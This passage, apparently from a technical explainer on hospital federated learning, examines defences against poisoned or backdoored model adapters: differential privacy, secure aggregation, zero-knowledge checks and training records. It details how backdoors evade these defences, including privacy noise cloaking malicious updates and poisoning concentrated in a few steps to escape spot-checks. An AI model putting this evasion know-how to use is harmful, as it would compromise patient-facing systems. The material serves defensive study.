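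where F₁ and F₂ are the two average confidences. If the models give level 2 an average of 90% and level 3 an average of 5%, the answer withstands one bad unit at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers the leading answer's confidence. Xie and colleagues found that moderate privacy protection gave the best certificates and that very strong protection made them worse. Hospitals with few notes pay the most, since differential privacy can cost more accuracy when local datasets are small, as Dang and colleagues point out.

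Multiplying by e^ε for each altered unit also gives a looser limit than necessary. Suppose training adds normally distributed noise once, and each altered record can shift the result by at most a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Ten records can then shift it by at most one standard deviation, which can raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to at most about 9%. For the same noise, with δ at one in 100,000, multiplying for each record gives a limit of about 30%. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets tighter certificates in this way, by tracking all the ε and δ pairs that a training method satisfies. It also corrects an earlier certificate that failed to account for how the effects of several altered records add up. The tests used small image collections, and each certificate required training many models.

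### Who adds the noise?

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, a 2020 paper, distinguishes local noise, which each participant adds before sending anything, from central noise, which the server adds when it merges the contributions. Local noise appeals to suppliers because they don't have to trust the server. But it gives the receiver no bound on what a hostile supplier can do, because that supplier can leave the noise out, or send any numbers it likes and claim the difference is noise.

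Local noise can even increase an attacker's influence, as Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, showed. Suppose 100 clinics vote +1 or −1 on whether a chest-pain rule is too lenient. To protect its vote, each clinic sends the true answer with probability (1 + ε)/2 and the opposite answer otherwise. The average message is then only ε times the true average, so the coordinator divides by ε. With ε = 0.1, five clinics that send +1 instead of −1 raise the estimate by

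2 × 5 / (0.1 × 100) = 1

which is half of the scale from −1 to +1. Without the privacy noise, the same five could have moved it by only 0.1. Cheu and colleagues prove that any local method in which participants don't interact has this weakness. They suggest checking that participants really run the agreed noise program, or using cryptography to get the effect of central noise without a trusted server.

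Noise can also hide a bad update from inspection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, found that attackers who followed the privacy rules were harder to detect than those who ignored them, but planted weaker backdoors. An attack designed to exploit this effect succeeded in 90.3% of cases on average against six defences, though it needs at least two cooperating participants. All the countermeasures the researchers tried reduced accuracy or privacy.

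The poisoning bound does hold when the receiver, or a server it trusts, limits each contribution and adds the noise itself. For example, when the hospital trains on the regional group's notes, it can cap each note's effect on every training step and add noise to the total. It can't do this for the children's adapter, because the adapter arrives already trained.

The noise has a larger effect in a small network. If the server adds the same amount of noise to the sum of the updates, the average of five updates contains 40 times as much noise as the average of 200. Even with 1,000 participants per round, the backdoor in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of them. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

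### Sums that hide their parts

Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn the sum of all updates without seeing any individual update. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals want to change a weight by 0.8, 1.1 and −14.3. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 7, and the second and third share 25.

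| Hospital | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 + 40 + 7 | 47.8 |
| Second | 1.1 − 40 + 25 | −13.9 |
| Third | −14.3 − 7 − 25 | −46.3 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the three values add up to −12.4, the correct sum. The coordinator can see that something is wrong, but not which hospital caused it. It can't calculate a median, run Krum or test each update on its own patients.

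Newer protocols let participants prove that a hidden update satisfies a rule. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), each participant scales its update to a standard length, then publishes a commitment for every parameter and another for the original length. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. The participant also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows only that the hidden numbers satisfy the rule. A coordinator could use such a check to reject the update of −14.3 without reading it.

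The proofs are short because their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but the commitments take up far more space. On a standard elliptic curve, the commitment for each parameter takes about 32 bytes. The medical adapters described earlier have 41.9 million parameters, so each update would need 1.3 gigabytes of commitments, compared with 84 megabytes for the adapter itself at two bytes per parameter. For the 1.13-megabyte chest X-ray adapters, the commitments would take only 9 to 18 megabytes.

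*Armadillo* (2025) also combines secure aggregation with checks on hidden inputs. It notes that two earlier protocols, RoFL and ACORN-detect, claim to keep updates private from a malicious server but give no formal proof. Armadillo's privacy proof does not cover an attacker who takes over different participants partway through a round.

Checking an update's length recovers only a small part of what secure aggregation hides from the receiver. A backdoored adapter of ordinary length would pass the check, and the coordinator still couldn't run the adapter on test notes. As a compromise, the partners could hide updates within small groups and take a vote among the groups' models. With 12 partners in four groups of three, a unanimous vote would withstand one bad partner, whereas it would withstand five if each partner had its own model.

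In current projects, privacy protection may seldom prevent the inspection of updates, because Kuo and colleagues found a trusted coordinator in every deployment, and these coordinators can inspect updates if the contract allows it. With only two partners, secure aggregation doesn't hide their updates from each other, because each can subtract its own update from the sum.

### What a shared adapter can reveal

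Suppliers have good reason to want privacy protection, even if they share only adapters. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered training sentences almost perfectly from the gradients that participants send during training, which show how each batch of text would change the adapter's weights. The reconstructions scored above 99 out of 100 on ROUGE, a measure of how many words and word pairs two texts share, even with batches of up to 128 texts. The attacker ran the server and had access to the base model and one participant's gradients in every round.

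The attack works on adapters that compress the model's internal signals through a narrow layer and expand them again. Chen and colleagues say it would not directly apply to other types, so it doesn't show that the LoRA adapters discussed here leak in the same way. A single finished adapter also gives an attacker less information than the gradients from every round. The test texts were film reviews and example sentences, which are usually shorter than a medical record. Of the two defences tested, differential privacy protected the text better, but it made the model much less useful.

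A supplier can also withhold whatever it trained on sensitive data. In *SecureGate* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026), each organisation trains one adapter on text with personal details masked and another on the original text, and shares only the first. Requests without the right access key reach only the shared adapter. This restriction cut the accuracy of one kind of privacy attack by a factor of up to 31.66. The design protects against partners who try to learn those personal details, so a receiver would still have to check the shared adapter for backdoors.

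Poisoning can also make private data easier to extract. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a review of how attackers can combine their methods, describes poisoning that makes a model memorise records more strongly or treat groups of people more differently. Somebody who can query the finished model can then more easily tell whether a given record was in the training data, or infer a sensitive attribute. A hostile member of a hospital network could use this to find out whether a particular child had been a patient at the children's hospital.

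Robust merging and admission gates might protect the partners' models and also their patients' privacy. Differential privacy also helps, because its guarantee covers every possible dataset, including one that other members have poisoned. The guarantee holds as long as whoever adds the noise is honest.

### What proof of origin establishes

A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this file. If a single character changes afterwards, the check fails. A component list names the base model, datasets and software that went into a carrier. If a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, the hospital can search its component lists for every carrier that used it. But the supplier writes the list and may leave something out.

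In federated learning, partners also need to know who took part in each round. In *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026), each organisation issues signed tokens that list what the holder may do in one training session, such as fetching the model or submitting an update. The holder also signs every request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. A gateway checks the token and the signature, then logs its decision with a fingerprint of the request.

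Such a log would help a hospital that later finds a backdoor and wants to enforce its contract. Fenoglio and Treleaven explicitly leave out defences against malicious updates, so the gateway will admit a poisoned update from an authorised partner. If the partners use secure aggregation, the log would show who sent each masked update, but not what was in it.

Trusted hardware can run a program in a protected area of the processor and sign a statement identifying that program. This could ensure that partners add noise as required, which is the concern Cheu and colleagues raise. It could also ease the conflict with secure aggregation if the protected program inspected each update and released only the merged result. The partners would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program.

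| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who signed this exact file | Whether the file was already poisoned |
| Component list | What the supplier declares it used | Whether the list is complete |
| Session log | Which member submitted which update | Whether the update is harmful |
| Trusted hardware | Which program ran | Whether its input was clean |

### A record of every training step

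None of this evidence, except perhaps trusted hardware, shows that an adapter came from the data its supplier names. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) provides a way to check this without repeating the whole training run. Nobody has to trust the trainer, which is the supplier's training program. A prover runs beside it and writes a record of the run. A verifier, who could be the receiver, knows the starting weights and checks the record afterwards.

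For each training step, the prover stores a fingerprint of the weights and of the training program's internal state, before and after the step, along with a hash of the data. Signatures chain the entries together, so nobody can remove or replace one unnoticed. Once the trainer has committed to a step's result, a random draw determines whether the prover repeats the step and compares the results. In the main tests, the prover repeated 1% of steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

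When the researchers spread undeclared changes to the data evenly over the training run, the method detected almost all that were large enough to matter. Changes concentrated in a few steps are harder to catch. If the trainer cheats in k steps and each step has a 1% chance of being repeated as a check, the probability that none of the k steps is checked is 0.99ᵏ, which is 5% for 300 steps but 95% for five. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues would fit into five steps of 50 documents each, although nobody has tested whether a backdoor planted so briefly would survive the rest of training. Adapter training often takes only a few hundred steps, so a receiver could ask for every step to be repeated, which would roughly double the computation.

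The guarantee also depends on a small component of the prover that the trainer must not be able to forge. The fast version protects this component by scrambling its code, which gives weaker protection than the cryptographic proof system that Liu and Sharma assume in their theory. Their tests covered training whole models, not adapters.

Even a perfect record covers only the path from the declared data to the weights. If the regional group declares all its chest-pain notes, including the 300 that its employee altered, the record will correctly show that the model learned from those notes. The record would also be accurate if an honest supplier's data came from a poisoned model, or if the declared data were number lists that carry a hidden preference. It does prevent a supplier from declaring clean data and secretly training on something else.

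The record also lets a verifier check whether a particular text was in the training data, which helps when a public source turns out to be poisoned. The search compares hashes of short passages, so it would miss a reworded copy. For patient notes, this search is a privacy problem, because anyone who has a copy of a note and permission to query the record can find out whether the supplier trained on it. Suppliers would therefore have to restrict who can run these searches.

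A training record could make a supplier's own noise useful to the receiver. If the record proved that the children's hospital trained with the agreed caps and noise, and the hospital could not choose the random numbers, the poisoning bound would cover a few bad records that an outsider slipped into its data. The bound would not cover poisoning by the hospital itself, which controls all the records. Nobody has tested combining a training record with the supplier's noise in this way.

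### What guidance and law ask of the receiver

Official guidance focuses mainly on origin and integrity. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track provenance, verify files with hashes and sign trusted revisions. It also recommends checking data for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in. The advice is sound, but the experiments on hidden traits show that this last check may find little.

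The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers poisoned data and poisoned models from suppliers in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and warns that existing defences are incomplete. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to monitor the risks of third-party data and models and to plan for their failure. A hospital that keeps an independent local model already has part of such a plan.

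The EU's AI Act lists triage systems for emergency patients as high-risk. A hospital that develops one and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider and has more duties than a hospital that only uses one. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Its data governance must cover where the data came from. It also needs written agreements with most component suppliers about the information and technical access it requires, which gives the hospital grounds to ask for training records. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list.

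None of these texts sets a maximum for a supplier's influence. A hospital that follows all of them still has to decide how many bad partners it wants to withstand and what rate of out-of-scope changes it will accept.
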